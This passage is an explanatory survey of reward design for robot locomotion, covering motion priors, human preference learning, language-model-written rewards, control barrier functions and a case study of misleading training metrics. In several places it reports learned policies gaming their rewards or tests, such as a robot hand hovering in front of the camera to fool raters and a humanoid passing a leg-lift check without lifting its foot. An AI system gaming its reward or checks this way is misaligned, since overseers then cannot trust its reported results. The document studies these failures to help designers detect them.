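Movement that the discriminator classifies as recorded gets a reward of 1, movement it can't classify (D = 0) gets 0.75, and movement it confidently classifies as the policy's gets 0. The two networks train together, so as the policy's movement comes to resemble the recording, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, which the policy then learns to remove. Because each pair covers only an instant, the robot can start a stride at any time and combine fragments of different clips.

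The recording was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. Escontrela and colleagues weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the reward for matching the commanded velocity at 0.35. In simulation, they compared this combination with the velocity reward alone and with an established reward that adds 13 hand-written style terms.

| Reward | Speed when commanded to go at 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
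|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity only | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| Velocity and 13 style terms | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Velocity and motion prior | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

The robot matched the commanded velocity most closely when trained with the velocity reward alone, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which the researchers judged too dangerous to try on the physical robot. With the motion prior, the robot was a little slow but used a fifth to a third less energy than with the hand-written terms.

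Escontrela and colleagues attribute the energy saving to the dog, since evolution has made dogs efficient walkers. They may be right, but the hand-written reward penalised torque with a weight of only 0.00001. A designer could probably have narrowed the gap by raising that weight.

On the physical robot, the policy paced at 1 metre per second and cantered at 2, with no reward term for either gait. Fu and colleagues' A1 also changed gait with speed, but it discovered its gaits through the energy penalty. Here the recording already contained both gaits, so whoever chose those few seconds of dog motion also chose which gaits the style reward would favour.

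The humanoid maker Figure describes a similar arrangement for its Figure 02 robot. The company says the reward encourages the robot to mimic human walking trajectories, including landing on the heel, pushing off with the toes and swinging the arms in time with the legs, because reinforcement learning might otherwise produce a gait without these features. Other reward terms cover velocity, power consumption and robustness to pushes and terrain.

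Figure also says that ten robots walked with the same network and no individual adjustments. This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no formula, weights or rate of falls. Figure doesn't say whether the reward tracks the trajectories moment by moment or only scores resemblance, so an outsider can't tell how free the robot is to depart from them.

### When the recording gets in the way

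Wu and colleagues trained a pair of robot legs with 12 motorised joints to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. They used a motion prior for the first three but not for running or jumping. They reasoned that the recordings cover the moderate, repeated movements of walking well, but a jump needs larger and faster movements than the recordings contain. The discriminator would therefore penalise the movements needed to jump high.

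All five gaits worked on the physical robot, with estimated success rates of 95 per cent for walking, 97 for goose-stepping, 85 for stairs, 96 for running and 83 for jumping. These figures don't show that the prior would have harmed running or jumping. The paper's direct comparison is between goose-stepping trained with the prior and jumping trained without it, which are different tasks. Wu and colleagues predict that a strong prior would turn the run into something like a fast walk, which is plausible, but they give no results for a run trained that way.

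Leaving out the prior also meant writing more of the reward by hand. The jumping reward has terms for height, take-off speed, landing on both feet together and not drifting sideways. It also has a penalty during the standing phase to stop the robot from making small, pointless hops. Even with the prior, goose-stepping needed extra terms for straight legs, lifted calves and the kick.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *T-GMP* that a fixed prior can do harm. They trained the Kuavo, a full-size humanoid with 28 joints, to cross several kinds of terrain, and measured how often it succeeded in simulation. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for four of the seven terrains.

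| Terrain | No prior | Fixed prior | Prior that depends on terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow beam | 79.7 | 86.7 | 96.9 |
| Raised platform | 93.4 | 90.3 | 96.1 |
| Stairs, going up | 86.3 | 89.1 | 96.5 |
| Stairs, going down | 85.6 | 82.6 | 93.8 |

The fixed prior helped on the beam, but on the platform and going downstairs it did about three points worse than no prior. These small losses are what one would expect if the prior applies one standard of natural movement to every kind of ground. People lower their bodies on stairs and spread their arms on a beam, movements that would look unnatural on a pavement.

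Guo and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator a map of the ground's height along with the robot's movement. They recorded people on each terrain, fitted the motion to the robot, and trained a separate expert policy for each terrain to remove impossible details such as floating feet. They then trained another network on about 30 minutes of the experts' movement to generate suitable motion for a given height map. The discriminator learned to tell this generated motion from that of the policy being trained, so the same posture could receive a high style reward on a beam and a low one on flat ground. When the researchers hid the map from the discriminator, success on the beam fell from 96.9 to 81.4 per cent.

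This version had the highest success rate on all seven terrains, and the physical robot crossed gaps, stairs, slopes and a beam 35 centimetres wide. However, every recorded movement needs a matching map of the ground, and large public collections of human motion lack these maps.

Guo and colleagues also reintroduced hand-written rules. They added a penalty for stubbing a toe or standing on an edge, and without it success going downstairs dropped to 85.9 per cent. They also partly specified the way the robot spreads its arms on the beam. They present this as a strategy the robot discovered, but they had added constraints to encourage balancing with the arms when they trained the experts that supplied the data.

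### Guidance from a simpler machine

A designer without suitable recordings can generate a reference motion from a simulated physical model. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* first trains a simple walker that moves only in a vertical plane. It has a single mass for a body, two springs for legs and a motor at each hip. With so few parts, it quickly learns to walk using only a reward for speed.

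At each moment, the method records the height of this walker's body and the horizontal and vertical position of each foot. A discriminator compares these five numbers with the same five from a simulated humanoid, whose reward is half forward speed and half resemblance to the simple walker.

At 4 metres per second, the humanoid's average error relative to the simple walker was 44.4 per cent lower than that of a humanoid trained for speed alone. The comparison favoured the first humanoid, because only it was trained to copy the walker and both were scored on how well they copied it. The error was 62.2 per cent lower for the height of the right foot but only 2.4 per cent lower for the left. All the tests took place in simulation on flat ground, with the humanoid unable to move sideways.

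The approach avoids copying a person's habits onto a machine with different motors and proportions. But the simple walker has no knees, arms or trunk, so the five numbers cannot describe them. The designer can again only hope that training finds something sensible for those parts.

### Choosing between two clips

A person can recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to describe in a formula and a one-legged robot can't learn it by copying a dog. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability to train simulated robots. Their program repeatedly showed a person two clips of the robot, each lasting one to two seconds, and the person picked the better one, called a tie or declined to judge.

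A network called the reward model learned from these choices. It assigns a reward to every moment, and the rewards within a clip add up to a total R. The model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 0.88. If the person picks clip 2 anyway, training adjusts the model to raise R₂ relative to R₁. Because people sometimes press the wrong key, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84. The policy trains on the model's rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its new movements supply the next clips. To use the person's time well, the program trained three reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

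The simulated hopper, a single leg with a foot, learned to do backflips in a row and land upright each time. To train it, a person spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons, each between two 1.5-second clips of its movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hopper collected about 70 hours of simulated experience in the process. The person watched at most 45 minutes of it.

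For comparison, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and other quantities. This reward also produced a backflip, but the researchers found it much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons of clips. The method's developers compared the clips and judged the result themselves, so someone else might have needed more comparisons.

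Christiano and colleagues also used contractors, who didn't know the method, for most of a set of eight standard tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. But the contractors followed written instructions. For the hopper's usual task, the instructions described a progress reward in words: prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and break ties by its height. For a four-legged body, the instructions put standing upright before speed, and the human choices then worked much better than choices generated from the real reward. The contractors were applying a specification that somebody had already written, and a small change in its wording mattered.

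The researchers took care not to reveal the task in other ways. They no longer ended an episode when the robot fell, because doing so gives the learner information about the task whatever the reward is. They also dropped the usual torque penalties, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. On a real robot, such a reward would not protect the motors.

### A hand in front of the camera

In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared in the video to be holding the object. The raters preferred those clips, so the reward model learned to score them highly and the policy produced more of them. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

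Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind use this case to argue that learned rewards can be gamed, just as hand-written ones can. The reward model may have captured the raters' choices quite accurately, but the camera's position led the raters to choose wrongly. With the diving A1, by contrast, the designers had measured speed along the wrong axis.

A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Asking for new comparisons throughout training corrects such errors, as long as the person comparing clips can see them.

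Some goals also need a reward model that takes earlier movement into account. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 comparisons to train the hopper to turn over twice in each jump. This worked with such a model but failed with one that scored each moment separately, because the hopper's posture after one turn looks much like its posture after two. A designer who wants a regular walk, or one without a limp, faces a milder form of the same problem.

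### Letting a language model write the reward

The terms and weights of a reward are computer code, which language models write well. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a plain-English description of a task and the source code of its simulator, but no existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. Eureka then trained a policy on each one that ran and scored each policy with a separate measure of success, called the fitness function.

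Ma and colleagues gave the language model the reward with the highest fitness, together with a summary of how the fitness and each reward term had changed during training. If a term had stayed flat, the model could rescale it, rewrite it or remove it. The model then wrote 16 new versions of the reward. When the feedback contained only the fitness, performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent on average. Each search lasted five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, so one task could involve 400 rewards.

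They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including two-legged and four-legged ones, and compared its rewards with those written by the experts who had built the tasks. Eureka's rewards did better on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The 83 per cent probably includes ties, since it equals 24 tasks, and the paper elsewhere describes Eureka as matching or beating the experts on 24.

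The experts had an advantage in the comparison because the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards, but Eureka also had one because it chose its rewards using the same fitness function used to judge the results. Many of the winning rewards bore little resemblance to the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated with them. When Eureka started from an expert's reward, it produced a better one than either the expert's or the one it had written without that starting point. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a formula. The hand-adjusted weights in earlier walking rewards make this plausible.

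### Which score picks the winner

Eureka automates the reward but not the fitness function, which came with each task. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success and express it as a number. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation because Eureka "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is".

That number is a specification, and the search optimizes hard for it. If a walking robot's fitness were simply its speed, Eureka would keep whichever of 400 candidate rewards produced the fastest policy, even if that policy hopped like Digit. The winning reward might contain sensible terms for posture and smoothness, and a reader might approve of every line, but those terms would have survived only because they helped the robot go faster.

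Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want, and they tested using human feedback instead on a simulated humanoid learning to run. A person watched each result and described in words what to change, and the language model revised the reward. They then showed 20 other people videos of this humanoid and of one trained with the reward that scored highest on the fitness function in the automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human feedback, which ran a bit slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

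Later systems have changed who or what does the judging:

- *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) trains simulated bodies with muscles. A model that can interpret video reviews the movement and guides the next revision, which removes the need for a person at each round. It has the rater's old problem, though, since the video still doesn't show torque.
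- *RF-Agent* (2026) reorganises the search as a tree of possible revisions and tests it on the same two collections of tasks as Eureka. A more thorough search makes a gap in the fitness function more likely to matter, for the same reason that a stronger learner does.
- *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small Eureka-style search using GPT-6 Astra, with two rounds of two rewards. The language model receives the results and decides for itself which candidate is better, with no fixed rule. This avoids relying on a single number, but the standard of success is now inside the model's judgement, where a designer can't read it as a formula.

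In that last system, the designers set the termination rules, the starting states and the learning algorithm before the search began, and the language model could revise only the reward. Such a search may therefore add reward terms to try to fix a problem caused by the termination rules.

The simulator is also part of the standard. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such systems, reports that when Eureka designed a reward in simulation without varied physics or a safety instruction, the resulting policy reached a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second on a physical Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The review also warns that a policy can earn a high fitness score while ignoring the instruction it was given. Both problems also occur with rewards written by people, but a language model can now produce them much faster.

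### A boundary the robot must not cross

Sometimes a designer can't describe the right movement but knows exactly what the robot must not do, such as walk into a pillar. A control barrier function enforces this more strictly than a penalty for collisions, which is weak because the robot may still collide occasionally if it earns enough reward for speed.

The designer defines a number h that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in forbidden ones. For a pillar, h can be the gap between the robot and the pillar in metres. The robot may then use only commands that satisfy:

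rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. With α = 2 per second, a robot 1 metre from the pillar may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 30 centimetres the limit is 0.6 metres per second, and at contact it is zero. Because the limit shrinks with the gap, in the ideal case a robot that starts safe never crosses the boundary.

A safety filter enforces this by replacing each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If the policy's command would move the robot straight towards the pillar at 1 metre per second from 30 centimetres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 metres per second. It leaves any sideways movement unchanged, so the robot can still walk around the pillar.

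A filter needs to know where the pillar is, and on a real robot that information is noisy. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use the filter only during training and add a reward term that teaches the policy to manage without it:

r = min(v_away + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

Here v_away is the speed away from the pillar, v is the velocity the policy commanded and v_safe is the filtered velocity. In the example, the first part is −1 + 0.6, or −0.4. With σ = 0.5, the rest is −0.47, so the total is −0.87 before weighting. The total would be zero for a command that needed no correction.

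They compared the parts of the method on a simple simulated task in which a disc has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often the disc succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | Not tested | 91.9% |
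| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without any protection. During training, the filter would correct the policy if it headed straight for an obstacle, so it did not need to learn to steer away. It came to depend on the filter, much as Yu and colleagues' simulated character came to depend on a wall.

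When the finished policy ran without the filter, most of the benefit came from the reward term, which was also written by hand but derived from a clear boundary instead of from trial and error. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the movement, the gap grew to 4.1 points, with 91.7 per cent success for the policy trained with the filter and 87.6 per cent for the one trained without it. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

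### Pillars and stairs on the G1

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the legs of a Unitree G1 and ran them without a filter. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and avoided the collision. A camera located the obstacles, which the policy treated as cylinders.

On stairs, the danger is catching a toe on the next step. The researchers defined h as the swinging foot's distance from an imaginary vertical plane at the front of that step. In training, the simulator supplied the position of the stairs. The physical robot could not see them, and judged when to climb and how high to lift its feet by sensing its own joints and movement. It climbed steps 30 centimetres high, about twice the height of the outdoor stairs in the same tests. A policy trained without the changes clipped a step and stumbled.

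The barrier may not account for all of the stair policy's performance, because the reward also set the height of the swinging foot according to the step in front and penalised forces on that foot. The paper gives no success rates for the tests on the physical robot.

The mathematical guarantee also does not apply to the finished robot. It holds only while the filter is on, and only for a simplified robot that can set its velocity directly. Without the filter, the only protection is the policy's learned tendency to avoid the boundary, and in the disc task the policy still failed about one time in fourteen.

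### What fits behind a boundary

A barrier suits any measurable limit that the robot can avoid crossing by acting in time, such as a minimum distance from a person, the angle at which a knee reaches its stop, or the toe's minimum distance from a step. The energy limit on BRUCE was looser, because it applied to an average and allowed brief excesses.

A useful constraint against falling would have to exclude every state from which the robot cannot recover. Those states depend on speed, foot position, motor strength and the ground, so it isn't enough to require that the trunk stay at least 0.8 metres above the ground. A biped whose capture point lies beyond the reach of its next step will fall even if its trunk is still high, and by the time the trunk nears the height limit, no command can save it. Working out the full set of unrecoverable states for a whole humanoid is much of the problem that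 designers hoped to avoid by using reinforcement learning.

Style has no such boundary, because no single posture separates a natural walk from a shuffle. The difference lies in how movements follow one another, which a discriminator or a person watching a clip can judge. Constraints alone also can't make the robot move toward a goal. In the disc task, a disc that never moved would have satisfied every constraint, so Yang and colleagues still rewarded approaching the goal with up to 20 points per time step.

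## A 2026 humanoid whose training measures misled its designer

A simulated humanoid being trained to lift a leg satisfied a rule against falling by keeping both feet on the floor, yet it passed the automatic test of the lift every time. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) uses this and other failures of the same robot to argue that a training pipeline contains four proxies: the reward, the test that decides when to make training harder, the statistics that describe the policy's performance, and the reference motion. Any of them can indicate success when the behaviour the designer wanted is missing. Krakovna and colleagues had already counted the training environment as part of the specification, and Bora extends the idea to the designer's own tests.

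The robot is 1.91 metres tall, weighs 69 kilograms and exists only in simulation. Its policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg and one at the waist. Bora trained it on a laptop's graphics processor for 13,500 rounds of updates, which took about 14 hours and covered 154 days of simulated movement. The robot learned to stand and walk, then to walk faster, then to balance during fast arm movements, and finally to follow a leg movement. Each stage continued training the policy from the previous one.

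The evidence is limited. Bora worked alone, trained one robot from a single random seed, and ran no hardware tests. The simulation calculates the robot's mass as if its parts were solid, and its motor limits differ from those of the intended motors. One training history can't show how common these failures are. But some of the explanations are short algebraic arguments that hold for any robot trained with the same formulas, and other groups' results are relevant to most of the rest.

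### Creeping forward on a command to stand

Bora used a common formula to reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity. When the command is to stand still, the reward becomes exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the robot's drift speed and σ sets how much error the formula tolerates. Bora used σ = 0.5, the same value as in *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots.

For small speeds, the formula is close to 1 − v²/σ². Its slope at v = 0 is zero, so the robot loses almost no reward by drifting at a few centimetres per second. At 0.2 metres per second, v²/σ² is 0.16 and the robot still earns 0.85 of the full reward. Bora's robot crept forward whenever the command was zero.

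The flat top of the curve matters because drifting can have small benefits elsewhere, for example if stepping slightly forward is easier to balance than standing. Suppose drifting earns an extra 0.5 reward for each metre per second (an invented figure). At low speeds, this gain is larger than the loss, because the gain grows in proportion to the speed and the loss grows with its square. Total reward is highest at a drift of about 0.06 metres per second.

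The fix is a penalty proportional to the speed, applied only when the command is to stand. Bora gave it a weight of 1.5.

| Drift (m/s) | Reward lost through exp(−v²/σ²) | Reward lost through the linear cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In the invented example, each metre per second of drift now loses 1.5 and gains 0.5, so standing still scores highest. On the actual robot, drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Bora does not report how fast the robot crept before the repair. That speed matters because a flat curve explains slow creeping better than fast creeping. Under the original formula, 0.2 metres per second would be the best speed only if drifting gained about 1.4 per metre per second, which is too large to call a small benefit.

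The algebra is sound, and other designers already use similar remedies. When Digit had to stand, its reward used the size of the velocity error instead of its square. *SSR* applies a linear penalty to joint angles when the command is close to zero. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) rewards the robot for keeping its accumulated velocity error small. A drift of 0.02 metres per second is hard to detect at any one moment, but it adds up to 20 centimetres in ten seconds.

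### A waist with no term in the reward

Bora left out the penalty on waist rotation for training on rough ground, because the settings came from a robot that turns at its hips. The waist then stayed at its limit, 45 degrees to one side, at every time step. The logged statistics still looked better than those of the later, corrected policy, with an average reward of 27.4 compared with 25.7, and 2.8 per cent of episodes ending in a fall compared with 5.3 per cent.

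The two rewards are not strictly comparable, because the designer had to change the formula to correct the waist. The fall rates may well be accurate, and if so, the twist helped the robot balance or at least did no harm. The designer wanted the robot to face the way it walks, but none of the logged statistics measured whether it did.

Bora infers that the waist turned exactly 45 degrees because turning it gave a slight advantage that kept growing with the angle, so the best angle was the end of the joint's range. Bora did not measure how the return changes with the angle. A small penalty on the square of the angle would have prevented this. For example, if turning the waist adds 0.1 per radian to the return and the penalty is the squared angle, the best angle is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.

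In the final version, the robot is rewarded for matching a commanded waist angle. When commanded to turn 34 degrees, it held between 28 and 36. Other humanoids' training rewards also discourage waist rotation. *HULK* (2026) penalises the square of the rotation. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) penalises only rotation beyond 1.4 radians, about 80 degrees, which would not have prevented a 45-degree twist.

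### An average that hid a missed leg lift

To teach the leg lift, Bora wrote a reference motion by hand and started training with a reduced version of it. A program enlarged the motion whenever the robot's average tracking error was below 0.25 radians. The average covered ten joints and every time step of the motion.

Suppose one joint misses its target by e radians for a fraction ρ of the motion, while the other joints are perfect. Over T time steps, the errors add up to eρT. Dividing by the 10T measurements gives:

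average error = ρe/10

If one joint misses by e radians for 30 per cent of the motion, the average is 0.03e. The robot fails the test when the average reaches 0.25, which would take a miss of 8.3 radians, more than a full turn (6.3 radians). Even if the other joints add 0.05 to the average, the joint would have to miss by 6.7 radians, so no physically possible error in one joint was large enough to make the robot fail.

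The hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians), but this added only about 0.03 to the average error, which was logged at 0.06 to 0.07. The program enlarged the motion seven times, every 41 to 44 rounds of training, which was about as often as its rate limit of roughly 42 rounds allowed. The robot passed every check without lifting its foot off the floor. Adding a rule against falls did not help, because the robot could avoid falling by keeping both feet down.

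Bora recommends logging how often a robot fails such a test. If it never fails, the designer would have seen the same progress without the test. A capable robot could also pass every time, so a perfect record doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to check the robot.

The replacement test uses the largest error among the joints that the motion moves. It also requires the raised foot to reach a minimum height and to press on the floor with less than 1 newton for part of the movement. Such thresholds can also be too strict. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but the half-size reference motion achieved only about 30 per cent. Running the reference motion without a learned policy reveals this problem before training starts.

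The best independent support comes from a physical robot. *HuB* (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to hold one-legged poses and compared its method with an earlier one, OmniH2O, trained on the same motions. In a test of standing on one leg, the OmniH2O policy did not keep the leg lifted and failed all five trials, while the *HuB* policy succeeded in all five. Yet their average position errors were almost the same, at 32 and 30 millimetres, and the OmniH2O policy had about half the average velocity error, so a designer who relied on these averages could have chosen the wrong policy.

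A low fall rate can mislead in the same way. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight published humanoid policies in simulation on 90 one-legged motions. The policies had not been built specifically for balance, and none held a clean stance on any motion. The most robust policy fell in only 19 per cent of trials, so a test that counted falls alone would have rated it fairly highly. In the other 81 per cent, it stayed up by hopping or putting its raised foot down.

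Bora goes further and claims that training optimises against a curriculum test just as it does against a reward. The leg lift does not show this, because the robot earned nothing for passing and there was only one policy to test. The reward and the search produced the flat-footed behaviour, and the test failed to detect it. The claim is more convincing when a program trains many policies and keeps those that pass.

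The curriculum also reset to easier settings without warning at each new stage, because Bora saved the policy's network but not the current difficulty. The top commanded speed had risen to 1.7 metres per second, but it restarted at 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 rounds. The average terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5. A better score after such a restart may only mean that the task became easier.

### Random movements that raised the foot

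Another statistic made the leg lift look partly successful, because the foot's measured height reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target during training. When Bora ran the same policy without the random variation that training adds to its commands, the foot did not rise at all.

The random variation was about 40 degrees at the ankles and 6 at the hips. It tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. The program recorded this as height, even though the foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. More data would have made the measurement more precise but no more relevant to the policy. Bora now turns off the variation during tests and counts height only while the foot presses on the floor with less than 1 newton.

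Zhou and colleagues also found that numbers logged during training were a poor guide to the finished policy. While training their own one-legged balance policy, they saved hundreds of versions and tested them separately. The training reward levelled off, but the share of clean stances varied widely from one saved version to the next. The version that balanced best was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward.

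### A weak push that looked worse than a strong one

To measure resistance to pushes, Bora restarted a batch of simulated robots together, waited a fixed time, pushed them all at once by suddenly changing their velocity, and counted the falls. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side, the size used in training, knocked over 88 per cent of the robots. A push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50 per cent.

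Robots that start together and run the same policy stay roughly in step, so the push reaches all of them at about the same point in the stride. The timing matters because a robot can't take a quick step with a leg that is carrying its weight. Suppose a push topples the robot only if it arrives during one particular tenth of the stride. The true fall rate is 10 per cent, but a synchronised test gives either 0 or 100, depending on how long after the start the push comes. Bora notes that adding more robots to such a test only makes the wrong number more precise.

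Bora then pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which is longer than one step cycle. The table shows the percentage of robots that fell, with pushes from four directions combined.

| Robot's task | 0.5 m/s push | 1.0 m/s push | 1.5 m/s push | 2.0 m/s push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 0.6 m/s | 3 | 27 | 35 | 47 |
| Standing still | 10 | 38 | 44 | 62 |

Falls now increased with the strength of the push, and a large difference between left and right disappeared. The correction is not quite perfect. If the cycle lasts 0.8 seconds, for example, a one-second window covers a quarter of it twice. A window lasting a whole number of cycles avoids this.

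Synchronised timing easily explains the difference between left and right, because the robot's legs are doing different things at any moment. It does not fully explain why the weaker push did more harm than the stronger one from the same side. Either the two pushes reached the robots at different points in the stride, or the weaker push was worse even at the same point, as may have happened in some tests on the physical Digit. Averaging over the stride would hide a weakness at one point, so a designer should look at the fall rate at each point as well as the average.

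Random timing was already in use. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) pushed a simulated four-legged robot at a random time between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds into each test, "to prevent bias due to specific postures". Park and colleagues had also used random timing. The *DeepMimic* figures, however, come from a single point in the walking cycle, so they may not hold for the rest of the stride.

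Synchronised starts can also harm training. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studied simulations that all start together and update the policy after a few time steps. Each update then uses biased data, drawn from only one part of the episode even when there are thousands of simulated robots, and the policy can forget what it learned about the other parts. Starting the simulations at different points made learning faster and improved the final policies. This doesn't confirm Bora's push results.

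Bora's program also gave a misleading summary of the push tests. It reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, even though 38 per cent of robots fell when pushed in another direction. To state how strong a push the robot can withstand from any side, the designer has to use the result for the direction in which it is weakest.

### A pose the robot could not hold

A better test would have exposed the failed leg lift but would not have taught the robot to lift its leg. Although the hand-written pose kept every joint within its limits, it put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot.

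The centre of pressure cannot leave the sole, so by the pendulum equation a mass 1 metre up and 0.21 metres to the side accelerates away from the foot at about 2 metres per second squared. The distance doubles in about 0.4 seconds. A reward determines which of the robot's possible movements scores highest, but it cannot make this pose possible to hold. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the random exploration. Each affected the quantity it targeted, but none made the robot stand on one leg once the random exploration was turned off.

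Bora then changed the pose. Tilting the supporting leg sideways at the hip, and the ankle by the same amount the other way to keep the sole flat, moves the centre of mass about 0.95 centimetres per degree. A tilt of 20 degrees moves it 19 centimetres, leaving it 2 centimetres off centre. Bora also added the reference motion directly to the motor commands:

joint target = default angle + 0.5a + r(t)

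Here a is the policy's output and r(t) is the reference motion's offset at time t. When a is zero, the robot follows the reference, so the policy only has to learn corrections. Without corrections, the foot stayed off the floor for the whole motion. Bora gives no results for a policy trained this way.

A policy that had to learn the tilt from the reward moved the joint only 1 to 3 degrees of the required 20. The pose was possible by then, so the policy probably fell short because a small shift of weight adds little reward until the foot can leave the floor. The same difficulty may have contributed to the seven earlier failures, which makes them weaker evidence about impossible references.

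Bora also claims, too strongly, that a robot tracking an impossible reference ends up with a qualitatively different behaviour "regardless of reward shaping". No reward can make the robot hold the impossible pose, but a suitable one can lead it to a similar pose that it can hold. *HuB* discards any motion that puts the centre of mass more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the supporting foot, which would rule out Bora's original pose. It also lets the robot depart from the remaining motions and penalises having the wrong foot on the ground. Without that penalty, success in simulation fell from 100 per cent to 74 per cent on one pose and 62 per cent on another. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) takes a related approach, giving less weight to tracking when the reference motion looks unstable.

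The clearest evidence that the reference matters comes from *Retargeting Matters* by Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), who fitted 21 human motions to the G1 in four ways and trained a policy on each version without adjusting the reward. For two long dances, one fitting method pushed the robot's body into the ground, by 60 centimetres in one case, and the policies trained on those versions almost never finished. Policies trained with the other three methods finished the dances at least 99 per cent of the time. But on 14 motions, all four versions worked almost every time. Araújo and colleagues suspect that enough work on the reward and on varying the simulation could overcome most flaws in a reference. In *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), a study of humanoid running, improving the reference and changing the reward each reduced tracking error.

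Checking the position of the centre of mass suits a slow leg lift, but dynamic walking would fail the check. The velocity of the centre of mass matters too. When Zhou and colleagues gave their policy both the position and velocity of the centre of mass relative to the foot, it held a clean stance on 98.9 per cent of the test motions. It did so on 66.7 per cent with the position alone and 55.6 per cent with neither. All three versions trained on the same motions with the same reward, so the difference came from what the robot could sense.
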